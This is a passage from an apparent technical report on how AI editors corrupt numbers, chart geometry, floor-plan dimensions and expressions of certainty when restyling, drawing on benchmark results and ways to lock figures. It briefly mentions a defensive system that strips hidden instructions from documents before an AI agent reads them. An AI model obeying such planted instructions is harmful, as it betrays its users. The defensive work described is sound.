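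A judge may also report something that is no longer there. For *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), researchers removed an essential part of an object from a picture and asked models whether it was visible. One small model recognised that the part was missing in only 29.4% of the edited pictures. Telling it to inspect the picture carefully, step by step, raised this to 45.6%. A judge that expects a living room to have a second window could make the same mistake after an editor replaces that window with a bookcase.

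### Why this costs more than comparing numerals

A few lines of code can check whether "£310,000" appears in two texts, and everyone will agree on the result. To compare two pictures of a living room, a program first has to determine what counts as a window, where each window ends and which windows in the two pictures correspond. ABACUS does this with a segmentation model, two detectors, a matching algorithm and occasionally a vision-language model. It then applies a fixed rule to compare the pictures, but the numbers it compares are estimates.

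The detectors in ABACUS also recognise only 80 categories of object, which include chairs and sofas but not windows or doors, so ABACUS couldn't check the owner's two windows. Detectors that accept any description would cover windows, but one of these, Grounding-DINO, was the least accurate counter in the test.

The check also raises false alarms. When an edit had produced the correct number of objects, ABACUS confirmed the count 92% of the time. Suppose an agency restyles 400 photographs of rooms and the editor keeps the right number of objects in 360 of them. If the check is equally reliable on those photographs, it would wrongly flag about 29 of the 360. Even if it also caught all 40 bad ones, more than 40% of its warnings would be false, and a person would have to look at every flagged picture to tell which ones.

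For a single advert, the owner can count the two windows and compare them with the original photograph. People are slower than programs and disagree about crowded scenes, but a living room has few windows. Small shifts in position are harder to see, so it helps to lay one picture over the other.

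## Charts, plans and drawings, where geometry carries the numbers

If an image editor moves the top of a bar in a chart, it changes a number, because the bar's height against the axis represents that number. A similar small shift to a sofa in a photograph of a living room loses no information.

Suppose the hospital draws its trial results as a bar chart, with a vertical axis that runs from 0% to 100% and is 400 pixels tall. Each pixel is then worth 0.25 percentage points. In general, a bar h pixels tall on an axis H pixels tall, running from a to b, has the value

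v = a + (h / H)(b − a)

In the hospital's chart, a 50-pixel bar shows the treated group's 12.5%, and a 72-pixel bar shows the untreated group's 18%. The hospital asks an image editor for friendlier colours, but the editor also makes the treated bar 12 pixels taller. The change is only 3% of the axis height, but the bar now shows 15.5%. The gap between the groups shrinks from 5.5 percentage points to 2.5, so the chart now shows less than half of the treatment's benefit.

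The same 12-pixel shift can matter more on a logarithmic axis. If the axis is the same height and runs from 1 to 10,000, every 100 pixels multiplies the value by ten, so the shift raises the value by about 32%.

The axis can change too. If the editor changes the top label from 100% to 120%, every bar's value rises by a fifth, even though the bars stay the same height. If it shrinks the whole chart evenly, every bar gets shorter but no value changes. A chart extractor therefore has to read each bar relative to its axis, because comparing heights in pixels would miss the first change and wrongly flag the second.

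Colour can be content as well as style. A heatmap shows values as coloured cells in a grid, so a new palette preserves the data only if the colour key changes to match.

### Charts scored by model judges

*Charts Are Not Images* (Li and colleagues, December 2025) divides charts into content and style and uses that division to build a benchmark called FigEdit. It defines a valid edit as one that keeps the data matched to the marks that represent them, the axes coherent and the legend correct. FigEdit has 30,836 instances covering ten types of chart. For each instance, a program edits the chart's specification and draws the result, which provides an exact correct answer for comparison.

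In the 3,400 style-transfer instances, the editor receives two charts side by side and has to copy one property from the right chart to the left, such as the background colour or bar spacing. The table gives the results for four editors, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Editor | Pixel similarity | Text similarity | Content preserved (judge, 1–5) | Instruction followed (judge, 1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
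| GPT-Image | 0.844 | 0.509 | 3.57 | 3.06 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.796 | 0.240 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.825 | 0.315 | 2.14 | 1.53 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.850 | 0.130 | 1.25 | 1.30 |

Pixel similarity here is SSIM, a standard measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Text similarity compares the characters that a text-recognition program finds in the two pictures. A model judge gave the scores in the last two columns.

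Imagen 4 had the highest pixel similarity but the lowest score for preserving content. This can happen because blank background fills much of a typical chart, so an image with the wrong bars can still match the original there.

The judge's scores don't measure how often a value changed. Its instructions mention data values, labels and titles together, so a misspelt title and a wrong bar both lower the same score. Some of the published scores also conflict. GPT-Image's overall preservation score for single edits is 1.71, but in a breakdown by instruction, its scores for eight kinds of edit range from 3.34 to 4.43. The breakdown omits background colour changes, but these are only about a seventh of the single edits, too few to pull the average down to 1.71.

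Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested newer editors in *ChartE3*, using 1,211 instructions for about 800 charts and covering 12 kinds of edit. GPT-5.1 compared each output with the original and with a correct version, then scored it for correctness (whether the requested change was right) and consistency (whether everything else stayed the same). The table shows consistency for the four kinds of edit closest to restyling, although some of the legend edits also change wording.

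| Editor | Colour | Font size | Legend | Lines and markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 4.82 | 4.74 | 4.66 | 4.69 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 4.55 | 4.53 | 4.57 | 4.61 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3.91 | 3.27 | 3.33 | 3.92 |
| BAGEL | 3.56 | 3.93 | 2.77 | 3.22 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.08 | 2.85 | 2.42 | 2.29 |
| OmniGen2 | 2.43 | 2.63 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 2.07 | 1.94 | 2.08 | 2.02 |

The scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5, so an average of 4.82 means the judge noticed an unintended change in between 4.5% and 18% of the colour edits. The share is 18% if every flawed output lost one point, and 4.5% if every flawed output lost all four.

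Here too, an editor that returns the picture unchanged gets a perfect score for consistency. When asked to change a value, BAGEL scored 4.05 for consistency but 1.46 for correctness, as one would expect from an editor that often changed very little.

Li and colleagues also had people rank the editors' outputs for 140 of the edits. When two outputs were compared, the judge and the people agreed on which was more consistent 87% of the time. This supports the order of the editors in the table. But many of the pairs must have been easy to rank, such as Nano Banana against InstructPix2Pix, so the agreement isn't evidence that GPT-5.1 would detect a bar 12 pixels too tall.

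The researchers sorted failures by hand and found that data errors made up 34% of Nano Banana's and 28% of Qwen-Image-Edit's. Those failures come from all 12 kinds of edit, including requests to sort or filter the data, so it remains unknown how often a change of style corrupts a value.

### Scoring every pixel by a fixed rule

*PaintBench*, from June 2026, scores edits without a judge. It has 600 chart-editing problems as well as pictures of simple shapes. A program draws each chart before and after the correct edit, so every pixel has a known correct value. The task closest to restyling is to recolour one bar and leave the rest of the chart unchanged.

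The scoring starts by dividing the pixels into those that should change and those that should stay. A pixel counts as correct if its colour is within a tolerance t of the right one, on a scale where differences up to 1 are invisible and differences above 10 look like distinct colours. Then

IoU = CE / (CE + IE + IP)

where CE is the number of pixels that should have changed and are correct, IE is the number that should have changed and are wrong, and IP is the number that should have stayed the same but didn't. The final score is the average IoU for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10.

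The table gives results for recolouring a bar, in per cent. The first two columns are also averages over the eleven tolerances.

| Editor | Bar's pixels correct | Other pixels correct | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 66.2 | 78.4 | 29.1 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 51.3 | 71.5 | 28.2 |
| Nano Banana 1 | 2.9 | 75.7 | 0.6 |
| LongCat-Image-Edit | 1.9 | 28.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.2 | 79.4 | 0.1 |
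| BAGEL | 0.0 | 74.1 | 0.0 |

*PaintBench* judges colour more strictly than ChartE3. The first Nano Banana got only 2.9% of the bar's pixels right in *PaintBench*, while ChartE3's model judge gave Nano Banana 4.82 out of 5 for the correctness of its colour changes. The two tests probably used the same model or close relatives. One of ChartE3's example instructions is to make a line "vibrant green", which allows many shades, but *PaintBench* has one correct colour for each problem. An editor that paints the right bar a noticeably wrong green scores zero, so a score near zero doesn't mean that the editor ignored the bar.

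The scores for the other pixels need similar care. If an editor shifts the colour of the whole background by between 1 and 2 units, people notice only if they look closely. Those pixels fail at tolerances 0 and 1 and pass at the other nine, so they score 9/11, or 82%. A faint tint could therefore explain most of the shortfall in Nano Banana 2's 78.4%, and the score doesn't mean that the model damaged a fifth of the chart.

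The combined score can be higher for a wrong chart than for a right one. For example, in a chart of 1,024 by 768 pixels, the size used in the test, a bar 50 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall on the 400-pixel axis has a value of 50.

- One editor gives the bar exactly the right colour but makes it 12 pixels taller. That spoils 600 pixels, so the score is 10,000/10,600, or 0.94. The bar now shows 53.
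- Another editor recolours the bar perfectly and keeps its height, but tints everything else by between 1 and 2 units. The IoU is about 0.01 at the two strictest tolerances and 1 at the others, for a score of 0.82. The bar still shows 50.

A deterministic check is useful only if it measures the property that should stay unchanged. To test whether the data survived, a program would have to locate the top of the bar and the axis in each output, work out the bar's value from them, and compare it with the true value. *PaintBench* has the true values for every chart, so it could feasibly add this check.

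Its results for small marks still suggest that restyling detailed charts is risky. Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2 had combined scores of 29.1 and 28.2 for a bar, but only 6.6 and 9.6 for recolouring a group of points in a scatter plot along with their trend line. In the pictures of simple shapes, editors typically changed one to eight times as many pixels as necessary when the area to edit was large, but about 50 to 1,400 times as many when it was smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Data points, tick labels and thin lines are small, and each can represent a value in a chart.

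### Repainting the picture or redrawing it from the data

The editors described so far all repaint the picture. The other option is to change the settings of the program that drew it. If the hospital still has the spreadsheet and the chart file, someone can change the colours and fonts without touching the data. The software will then draw the treated group's bar up to 12.5% again, and comparing the old and new files will confirm that the data is the same.

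Often only the picture is available, so a model has to reconstruct the data and the code first. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *RAGE-Vis*, describe a system that works this way:

1. The user uploads a picture of a chart.
2. A vision-language model rewrites it as code, with the data, the visual settings and the drawing instructions organised into editable fields.
3. The user asks for a change in ordinary language.
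4. The system finds the fields to change, along with any others that depend on them, and shows controls for both.

The fourth step prevents some errors that are common in repainting. For example, bars and legend squares can share one colour setting, so that they change together. The system also keeps track of how elements affect each other's position and size, since a larger title can push the legend down and a taller legend leaves less room for the plot.

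This route can still fail at the second step. If the model reads the 12.5% bar as 15%, the code will draw 15% in every later version. The image's resolution also limits how precisely anyone can read the chart. On the hospital's chart, a one-pixel error changes the reading by 0.25 points, more than the difference between 12.4% and 12.5%. On a thumbnail with an axis 100 pixels tall, the same error would change it by a whole point. Printed labels on the bars solve this, but a scatter plot rarely has them, and some of its points may be hidden behind others.

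Bian, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this route in *Beyond Static Charts* with a new benchmark, ChartInt. It covers interactive web charts, but some of its tasks use still pictures and concern only reconstruction and style. In these tasks, a model sees a picture of a chart and writes code to draw it as it is, with a requested change of style, or in the style of a second chart. GPT-4o then scores how well the result preserves the data, from 1 to 5.

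| Model | Redrawn as it is | Style adjusted | Style of another chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.77 | 4.21 | 1.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.69 | 3.99 | 2.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.44 | 4.08 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 3.73 | 3.21 | 1.94 |
| GPT-4o | 3.27 | 2.72 | 1.93 |

The strongest models read most charts well when that was their only task. Adding a request to change the style lowered scores by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The tasks contain different numbers of examples, so differences between the charts may explain some of that drop. But in one published example, Gemini 3 Pro was asked to restyle a chart and left out data labels that were in the original.

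Copying the style of another chart went much worse. In one case GPT-4o turned a line chart into a bar chart, apparently because it followed the reference too closely. Chart type counts as content here too, so it should have stayed the same.

Bian and colleagues compared the judge's scores with the consensus of five graduate-level raters on 200 samples and found an average difference of 0.54 points. An error that large makes the score for any single chart unreliable, but it can't explain the collapse in the last column.

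A second measure counts how many pieces of text in the output match the reference. It relies on a model only for text recognition, but it counts two strings as a match if they are at least 85% similar. So "£340,000" matches "£310,000", because seven of the eight characters are the same. A single wrong digit will generally pass in any label of seven characters or more.

ChartE3 includes a direct comparison of the two routes. GPT-5.1 edited the charts by writing code, and 93% of its programs ran.

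| Method | Correctness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana, repainting | 4.18 | 4.65 |
| GPT-5.1, writing code | 3.97 | 4.31 |
| GPT-Image-1.5, repainting | 3.79 | 4.28 |

The best repainting model scored higher than the code, even though GPT-5.1 was also the judge and may have favoured its own code. However, the consistency score covers appearance as well as data. Redrawn charts tend to have slightly different fonts, margins and line widths, and a judge may mark them down for these differences even when every value is right. The comparison therefore doesn't settle which method preserves the numbers better.

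Even some of the reference charts in ChartE3 are based on reconstructed code. When a source chart had no code, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote some, and the researchers accepted it if it ran and its output scored above 0.7 for similarity to the original on CLIP, a general measure of resemblance between images. That threshold is lenient, since BAGEL's outputs averaged 0.89 on CLIP similarity to the correct charts but 1.84 out of 5 for correctness. Three people inspected all the finished examples and removed or repaired faulty ones, but small errors in unlabelled values would be hard to see.

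Redrawing the chart with code is clearly the better choice for someone who has the original data. For someone with only a picture, code helps mainly when the chart will be edited several times. The model reads the values from the picture only once, and the user can check for errors by drawing the reconstructed chart in its old style and laying it over the original. Later changes to the colour settings can't move a bar as long as they leave the data in the code alone, whereas each repainting could move one. A model that rewrites the whole program for every request could alter a value each time.

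### Floor plans, rooms and technical drawings

None of these four benchmarks measures the effect of restyling on floor plans, photographs of rooms or technical drawings, so they give no error rates for wall lengths, door openings, proportions or written dimensions. *PaintBench* mentions engineering drawing only as a possible extension. The evidence on rooms in the previous sections is mainly examples, such as a rectangular table that became round.

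*PaintBench* includes a related task in which the editor has to resize a simple shape by a stated factor or to match another shape. GPT-Image-2 scored 7.8% and Nano Banana 2 scored 3.0%. The task tests object editing rather than style change, and the score also penalises wrong colours. Still, if editors have this much trouble producing a specified length, they may also fail to preserve lengths that the prompt doesn't mention.

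A floor plan often gives the same dimension twice, once as a number and once as the length of a line. Suppose a living room is 7 m by 4 m, and the plan uses 50 pixels per metre. The long wall is 350 pixels, with "7.00 m" written beside it. A model is asked to make the plan look hand-drawn, and it moves the end wall out by 10 pixels. The drawing now shows a room of 7.2 m by 4 m, or 28.8 m² instead of 28 m², but the label hasn't changed, so a check of the numerals alone would miss the error.

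This repetition also makes some errors detectable without the original. If ℓ is the length of a line in pixels and d is the dimension written beside it, the ratio

s = ℓ / d

should be the same for every wall on a plan drawn to scale. Here it is 50 for the other walls and 360/7, or about 51.4, for the long one, so either the wall or its label is wrong. Resizing the whole plan changes all the ratios equally and does no harm. The test can't reveal which of the two is at fault, and it misses any error that changes both in proportion.

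How much each error matters depends on the drawing. Many technical drawings carry a note to follow the written dimensions and not measure the lines, so a changed digit could lead someone to cut a part to the wrong size, while a slightly displaced line might do no damage. On a plan without written dimensions, a buyer has to judge size from the lines. If every length grows by 3% while the scale bar stays the same, the areas grow by about 6%, and a 74 m² flat looks like one of 78.5 m².

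In a photograph of a room, the camera shouldn't move when only the style changes, so the corners of the walls and windows should stay where they were. If the camera squarely faces a 4 m wall that is 1,200 pixels wide in the image, a 300-pixel window is 1 m wide. If restyling widens only the window, to 330 pixels, it appears to be 1.1 m wide. A count of the windows would miss this, and the looser overlap test described in the previous section would allow it.

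Researchers could measure these errors with the method behind FigEdit. They could draw plans from files with known geometry, ask editing models to redraw them in watercolour or pencil, and measure the walls in the results. For rooms, a three-dimensional model could supply both the original picture and the true position of every corner. The measurements would need a tolerance, because some styles blur the lines being measured. At 50 pixels per metre, a watercolour line 6 pixels wide covers 12 cm, and a viewer can't tell where within it the wall should be.

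## Ways to hold figures fixed during an edit

Redrawing a chart from its data prevents the model from changing the values, but a patient leaflet has no data file to work from. If a hospital wants a figure such as 12.5% to stay the same in a friendlier version, it can tell the model to keep the numbers, check the result and retry if any have changed, list the facts before the rewrite, or lock the figures so that the model can't change them.

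### Telling the model to keep the numbers

The simplest method is to tell the model in the prompt to preserve every number. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) used this instruction when a language model paraphrased 400 test questions, and a program compared the numbers before and after. The numbers rarely changed. But six paraphrases, all from the set with the longest questions, stopped mid-sentence, so any figures in the remaining text could be lost despite the instruction.

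Other lines in the same prompt can also interfere. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) measured this in translation rather than restyling. Hindi has its own digits, so 12 can be written १२. The prompt asked for Hindi digits in ordinary prose but international digits in code, equations and web addresses, where a Hindi digit could break a program or a link. The model sometimes used Hindi digits in those places too.

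The prompt ended with a reminder that stressed Hindi digits. When the researchers removed it, violations fell from 1,012 to 607 and affected documents from 95 to 79. The translations still used Hindi digits in prose as often as before, so the reminder had apparently done only harm.

The deleted line was a style request that the model had also applied to text that should have stayed fixed. Similarly, an owner who asks for a warmer advert with "numbers written as words" could get a phone number spelled out in words. Deleting the line left 607 violations of a different rule, which was still in the prompt.

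The overall quality score barely reflected the difference, rising from 96.0 to 96.1 out of 100, and the model that gave the score was also the translator. The evaluator flagged legitimate mathematics when instructed more firmly and missed real errors when the instruction was gentler.

### Checking and trying again

A program can compare the figures after each rewrite and rerun the model if they don't match, as was done for the paraphrased mathematics problems in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that wrote the paraphrases, solve both versions of each problem. It gave both versions the same answer in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the language and problem set. Some mismatches were probably Gemini's own arithmetic mistakes, since it got up to 14% of the original problems wrong. Others may come from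 paraphrases that kept every number but changed the problem.

Retrying removes only the errors the check can detect. Suppose 40 of 1,000 rewritten leaflets have a wrong numeral and another 10 have two percentages swapped. If the program regenerates the 40 until their numerals match, no wrong numerals remain, but about 10 leaflets still have swapped percentages.

A check can also be too lenient about the figures themselves. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, describe a system that adjusts reading passages to a chosen level of difficulty. This is close to restyling, because the content is supposed to stay the same. The system works like this:

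1. A program estimates the passage's difficulty from four readability formulas.
2. If the passage is too hard or too easy, a model replaces words, restructures sentences or does both.
3. The program calculates what share of the source's named entities (E), numbers (N) and keywords (K) the edited passage still contains.
4. It accepts the edit if the combined score is at least 0.72 and the difficulty is on target or closer to it. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries another kind.

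The combined score is

F = 0.45E + 0.35N + 0.20K

An edit that loses half the numbers but keeps all the entities and keywords scores 0.45 + 0.175 + 0.20 = 0.825, so it passes. N can fall to 0.2 before the score drops below the 0.72 threshold, so an edit can lose four numbers out of five and still pass. For some small edits the system requires 0.85, which would stop an edit that lost half the numbers but not one that lost three out of seven.

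Accepted passages averaged 0.92 to 0.93 in 240 runs with three models. The published averages don't show how many of the missing items were numbers and how many were keywords. If all were numbers, 77% to 80% of the numbers survived, and if all were keywords, every number survived.

The score also does not penalize invented figures, and Zhou and colleagues point out that changing "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" would pass. Requiring N = 1 as a separate condition would at least prevent entities from offsetting missing numbers in the score.

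It also matters whether the check runs automatically. Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 wrong numbers in 24 papers that AI agents had drafted, an average of almost six per paper. They then had an agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise each paper in response to a review. This tests correction during revision, a broader task than restyling. The table shows how many of the planted errors remained in each paper and how many turns the agent took.

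| How the check ran | Errors left per paper | Turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Agent could run it, with rules in the prompt | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| No check, but some edits refused at random | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of edits with wrong numbers | 0 | 19.9 |
| Software filled in the numbers | 0 | 7.8 |

Offering Sonnet the check made almost no difference, but when the check ran automatically, it removed every planted error. Warnings that included the correct value worked as well as refusing the edit and took less than half as many turns. Random refusals had little effect, so the improvement came from the check itself rather than from slowing the agent down.

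When the check was optional, the larger Claude Opus 5.5 left no planted errors and the smaller Haiku 5.5 left about one in seven, but automatic messages worked for all three models. Every planted error involved a number that already had a correct formula, which made checking easier. Restyling has a similar advantage because the source supplies the correct values.

### Listing the facts before the rewrite

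A third method starts by recording the text's content. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) describes a system that rewrites documents to remove hidden instructions before an AI agent reads them. An ordinary paraphrase can also remove these instructions, but it may remove the figures too.

Pai's example is a sentence from the annual report of the American company CECO Environmental. One segment's sales rose by $116.9 million to $380.1 million in 2023, from $263.2 million the year before. Organic growth accounted for $66.2 million of the increase, or 56.6%, and acquisitions for $50.7 million. The paraphrase mentions "substantial revenue growth in 2023" from organic expansion and acquisitions, keeping only the year out of seven numerals. Everything in the new sentence is true, so a reader without the original has no reason to suspect anything is missing.

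PARSE has one model list the facts in a text and another rewrite the text with an instruction to include them all. The first model then checks the rewrite for each fact. If any are missing, the second model tries once more with the missing facts named.

A list of facts can protect more than a list of numerals, because each fact can include what its number describes. If the hospital's list says that 12.5% of the treated patients relapsed, a rewrite with the two percentages swapped contradicts it.

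But the method doesn't protect a figure that the first model leaves off the list. A program could catch some of these omissions by comparing the numerals in the list with those in the source before the rewrite begins. The final comparison also relies on a model's judgment, and a fact can still be missing after the single retry. Pai didn't record how many facts survived or how often a retry was necessary, so the method's effect on figures is unmeasured.

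### Replacing the figures with placeholders

The hospital can also replace the figures with placeholders before sending the text to the model. A program would turn the trial sentence into "The trial enrolled N1 patients; N2 of the N3 treated and N4 of the N5 untreated relapsed within N6 months." The model rewrites that version, and the program puts the original figures back.

Translation software used placeholders to protect figures before today's chatbots existed. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) describes placeholders for numbers and names. *Toward a full-scale neural machine translation in production* (2017) reports that the travel site Booking.com used them for distances and times because its translation model often mishandled both.

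In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) measured how well placeholders survive in newer models. A program replaced names, health service numbers, bank details and other personal data in synthetic documents. Two small language models then summarised each document and wrote a reply to it, and the program restored the data. Both tasks require the placeholders to survive a rewrite, as they would in restyling.

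In English, the test recorded one failed restoration in 760 answers, and a manual check showed that this was an error in the evaluation program. The models had altered 65 placeholders, but the software restored them all. An earlier version couldn't recognise placeholders with a missing bracket and lost 6 of 1,455 with one of the models. *PromptGraph* (2026) is stricter and leaves altered placeholders unrestored. That may be safer for a leaflet, since a visible gap is easier to notice than a wrong number.

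The near-perfect result covers only placeholders that appeared in the answers. With another tool's tags and prompt, one model left out all the tags in more than half of its answers. A restyling program therefore has to check that every placeholder is still there. It also has to check for extra ones, because one of the models added 21 in its English answers.

Beskorovainyi's test didn't check whether each value returned to the right place. Locking the digits doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, called a binding error. If the model swaps N2 and N4, the program will restore both percentages exactly but assign the higher relapse rate to the treated patients.

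### Agreement, context and rounding

A restored value may not fit the grammar of its new sentence. In Beskorovainyi's Russian documents, only about 95% of names were restored correctly, mainly because the software gave surnames the wrong endings. *Modeling Target-side Inflection in Placeholder Translation* (2021) uses a model to choose the right form of a restored term.

Numerals usually keep their form, but the words around them may have to change. An advert template with the placeholder "N1 bedrooms" produces "1 bedrooms" for a one-bedroom flat, and "a N2-minute walk" produces "a 8-minute walk". Russian is harder, because the word for "room" takes different forms after 1, 2 and 5.

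Replacing a value with a placeholder removes information the model may need. *Localizing Open-Ontology QA Semantic Parsers in a Day Using Machine Translation* (2020) found that placeholders tended to make translations worse, because the real values provide useful context. When restyling text, a model might write "a mere N2 minutes from the station" when the walk takes 25 minutes. It also can't compare N2 with N4, so it may describe a fall as a rise.

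One solution is to substitute other numbers during the edit and restore the originals afterwards. *ReCast* (2026), which protects private data in charts and speech, replaces most values with random ones in the same order of size, so the model can still identify the larger of two values. But the ratios change, so the model might add that a value had "nearly doubled" when it hadn't. If restoration fails, readers could also mistake a substitute for the real figure. *ReCast* leaves whole numbers up to 15 unchanged because they are often counts or labels, so the flat's three bedrooms would not be protected.

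Rounding is a separate problem, because a placeholder that always returns 12.5% prevents the leaflet from using "one in eight" or "13%". When software fills in the numbers in Nguyen and Bagci's system, the agent can choose how many decimals to print, but the program still needs a rule for ties. Rounding halves up turns 12.5% into 13%, while Python's built-in function rounds halves to the nearest even number and gives 12%. The words around a placeholder can also make a figure misleading, since "nearly N1 square metres" would imply that the 74 m² flat is smaller than 74 m².

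### Editing only the marked parts

The program can instead leave the figures visible and let the model replace only certain passages. The prompt in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) includes the full text for context but instructs the model to rewrite and return only the listed sentences. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), the model returns a list of replacements for numbered gaps. If a program inserts the replacements into the original, everything outside the marked passages stays unchanged. The file tools that Laban and colleagues gave their models had no command for targeted edits.

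This guarantee is stronger than any instruction, but it limits the restyling. If the program locks every sentence that contains a figure, those sentences keep their old tone, and the model would have nothing to rewrite in the trial sentence. If it locks only the numerals, the model must work with the short fragments between them, such as "of the" and "treated and", in a fixed order. The model can still make the sentence false by swapping "treated" and "untreated" or changing "within" to "after", even though the numerals stay the same.

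### What locked figures no longer reveal

Checking figures that the model was free to change can provide evidence about how carefully it worked. Suppose it rewrites 80 of 100 adverts carefully throughout and the other 20 carelessly. If all the careful rewrites keep their figures but only half of the careless ones do, 90 pass the check and 80 of those are careful. A rewrite that passes then has an 89% chance of being careful, up from 80% before the check.

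If software locks the figures, all 100 adverts pass, and the chance that a passing advert was rewritten carefully is still 80%. The prices are safer, but finding them unchanged doesn't help show whether the model invented other details, such as a quiet street. A pass is evidence of care only if careful rewrites are more likely to pass than careless ones, and perfect locking makes both certain to pass.

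Retrying until the figures match has much the same effect. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their results. Their system reached the target difficulty in 92.5% to 98.8% of runs, but it kept editing until readability formulas gave the desired score, and they measured success with the same formulas. The results show that the system can control the score, but not that people find the passages easier to read.

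An agency that wants to protect its figures and also measure how often the model changes them has to take the measurement before the software intervenes. If it retries failed rewrites, it can record how many first attempts kept every figure. Nguyen and Bagci's tool has a mode for this, which logs each result without showing it to the agent. If the agency uses placeholders, it can also rewrite a sample of adverts with the real figures left in, check the results, and publish only the versions made with placeholders.

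## How meaning changes while the figures stay the same

Suppose a medical summary contains this made-up sentence:

"Among 1,240 patients followed for 24 months, poor sleep may be associated with a 12% higher risk of relapse."

Someone asks a chatbot to make it clearer and gets this:

"Among 1,240 patients followed for 24 months, poor sleep causes a 12% higher risk of relapse."

Both versions contain the numerals 1,240, 24 and 12%, so retention and precision are both 1. Each number also still describes the same thing, so there are no binding errors. But the rewrite drops "may", which turns a possible finding into a definite one. It also changes "associated with" to "causes", so a doctor might now expect that treating a patient's insomnia would help prevent a relapse.

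### How often rewriting changes certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models make a statement sound more or less certain. In one example, a radiology report gives a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a larger space behind the breastbone, but the model's paraphrase gives it as the cause.

Five models rewrote 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they expressed uncertainty. The models paraphrased every sentence, a task close to restyling. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as New York Times reporting and simplified the radiology sentences for patients.

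A sixth model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each rewrite with its source without being told which was which. It rated which text expressed the main finding with greater certainty, on a five-point scale with "no clear difference" in the middle. It rated every pair twice, once in each order, and a pair counted as unchanged if the two ratings favored different texts. The table shows the percentage of rewrites rated more or less certain than their source, even slightly.

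| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Journalistic habits explain some of the changes in the news column, since Claude and Gemini often used stronger verbs such as "discovered". But in published news reports of the same findings, human journalists changed the certainty in only 23.9% of cases. The comparison is rough, because the journalists may have known more about the research than they could learn from one sentence.

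Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. For the radiology sentences, all of the five models except Llama raised it 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it. For the scientific sentences, three models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often, and the other two were roughly balanced. The imbalance was small in the scientific paraphrases, where certainty rose in an average of 26.7% and fell in 23.9%. In the news versions, it rose in 39.7% and fell in 24.6%.

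Repeated paraphrasing made the radiology sentences steadily more certain. Compared with the originals, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For four of the five models, the share of sentences that became less certain stayed below 15%. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. The radiology sentences had about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific ones, so the models had more to remove. Once a "possibly" is dropped, it is also missing from the text given for the next paraphrase, so the model has no basis for restoring it.

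Larger models didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of the news rewrites, less often than Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did so in 46.1%, slightly more often than the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano. Newer models have since replaced these.

Language models may already be removing expressions of doubt from published research. *SciZoom* (2026) counted words such as "may", "possibly" and "suggest" in machine-learning abstracts and found 22.8% fewer of them after language models came into wide use. Assertive words such as "prove" and "demonstrate" were about as common as before. Comparing two periods can't show that the models caused the drop.

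### How far people agree about certainty

To test the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare 240 of the text pairs. The people's agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was only about 0.25. The formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 0.25 means that people disagreed three quarters as much as they would have by chance. The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human verdict, and a typical person's had 0.34 with the average of the others.

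The judge is therefore about as good as one person, but one person can't reliably tell whether a particular rewrite sounds more certain than its source. So a hospital couldn't approve or reject a leaflet based on a single verdict.

The weak agreement also makes the totals in the table less trustworthy than the difference between increases and decreases. Random mistakes by the judge would raise the totals but largely cancel out in the difference. Subtraction wouldn't remove a consistent bias, such as a tendency to mistake fluent prose for confident prose.

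The same problem affects a test of stricter prompts. When the prompt told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty, changes in the scientific paraphrases fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and increases and decreases became about equal. Random mistakes by the judge would produce that balance, but so would real changes in both directions. The judge rated 87.5% of GPT-5.4 nano's simplified radiology sentences as no different from the originals, so it doesn't make mistakes that often on every kind of text.

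Any such error rate also depends on whether making a claim sound slightly more confident counts as changing its meaning. This may be why the annotators in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* found so few changes of meaning.

### Grammar edits that change the argument

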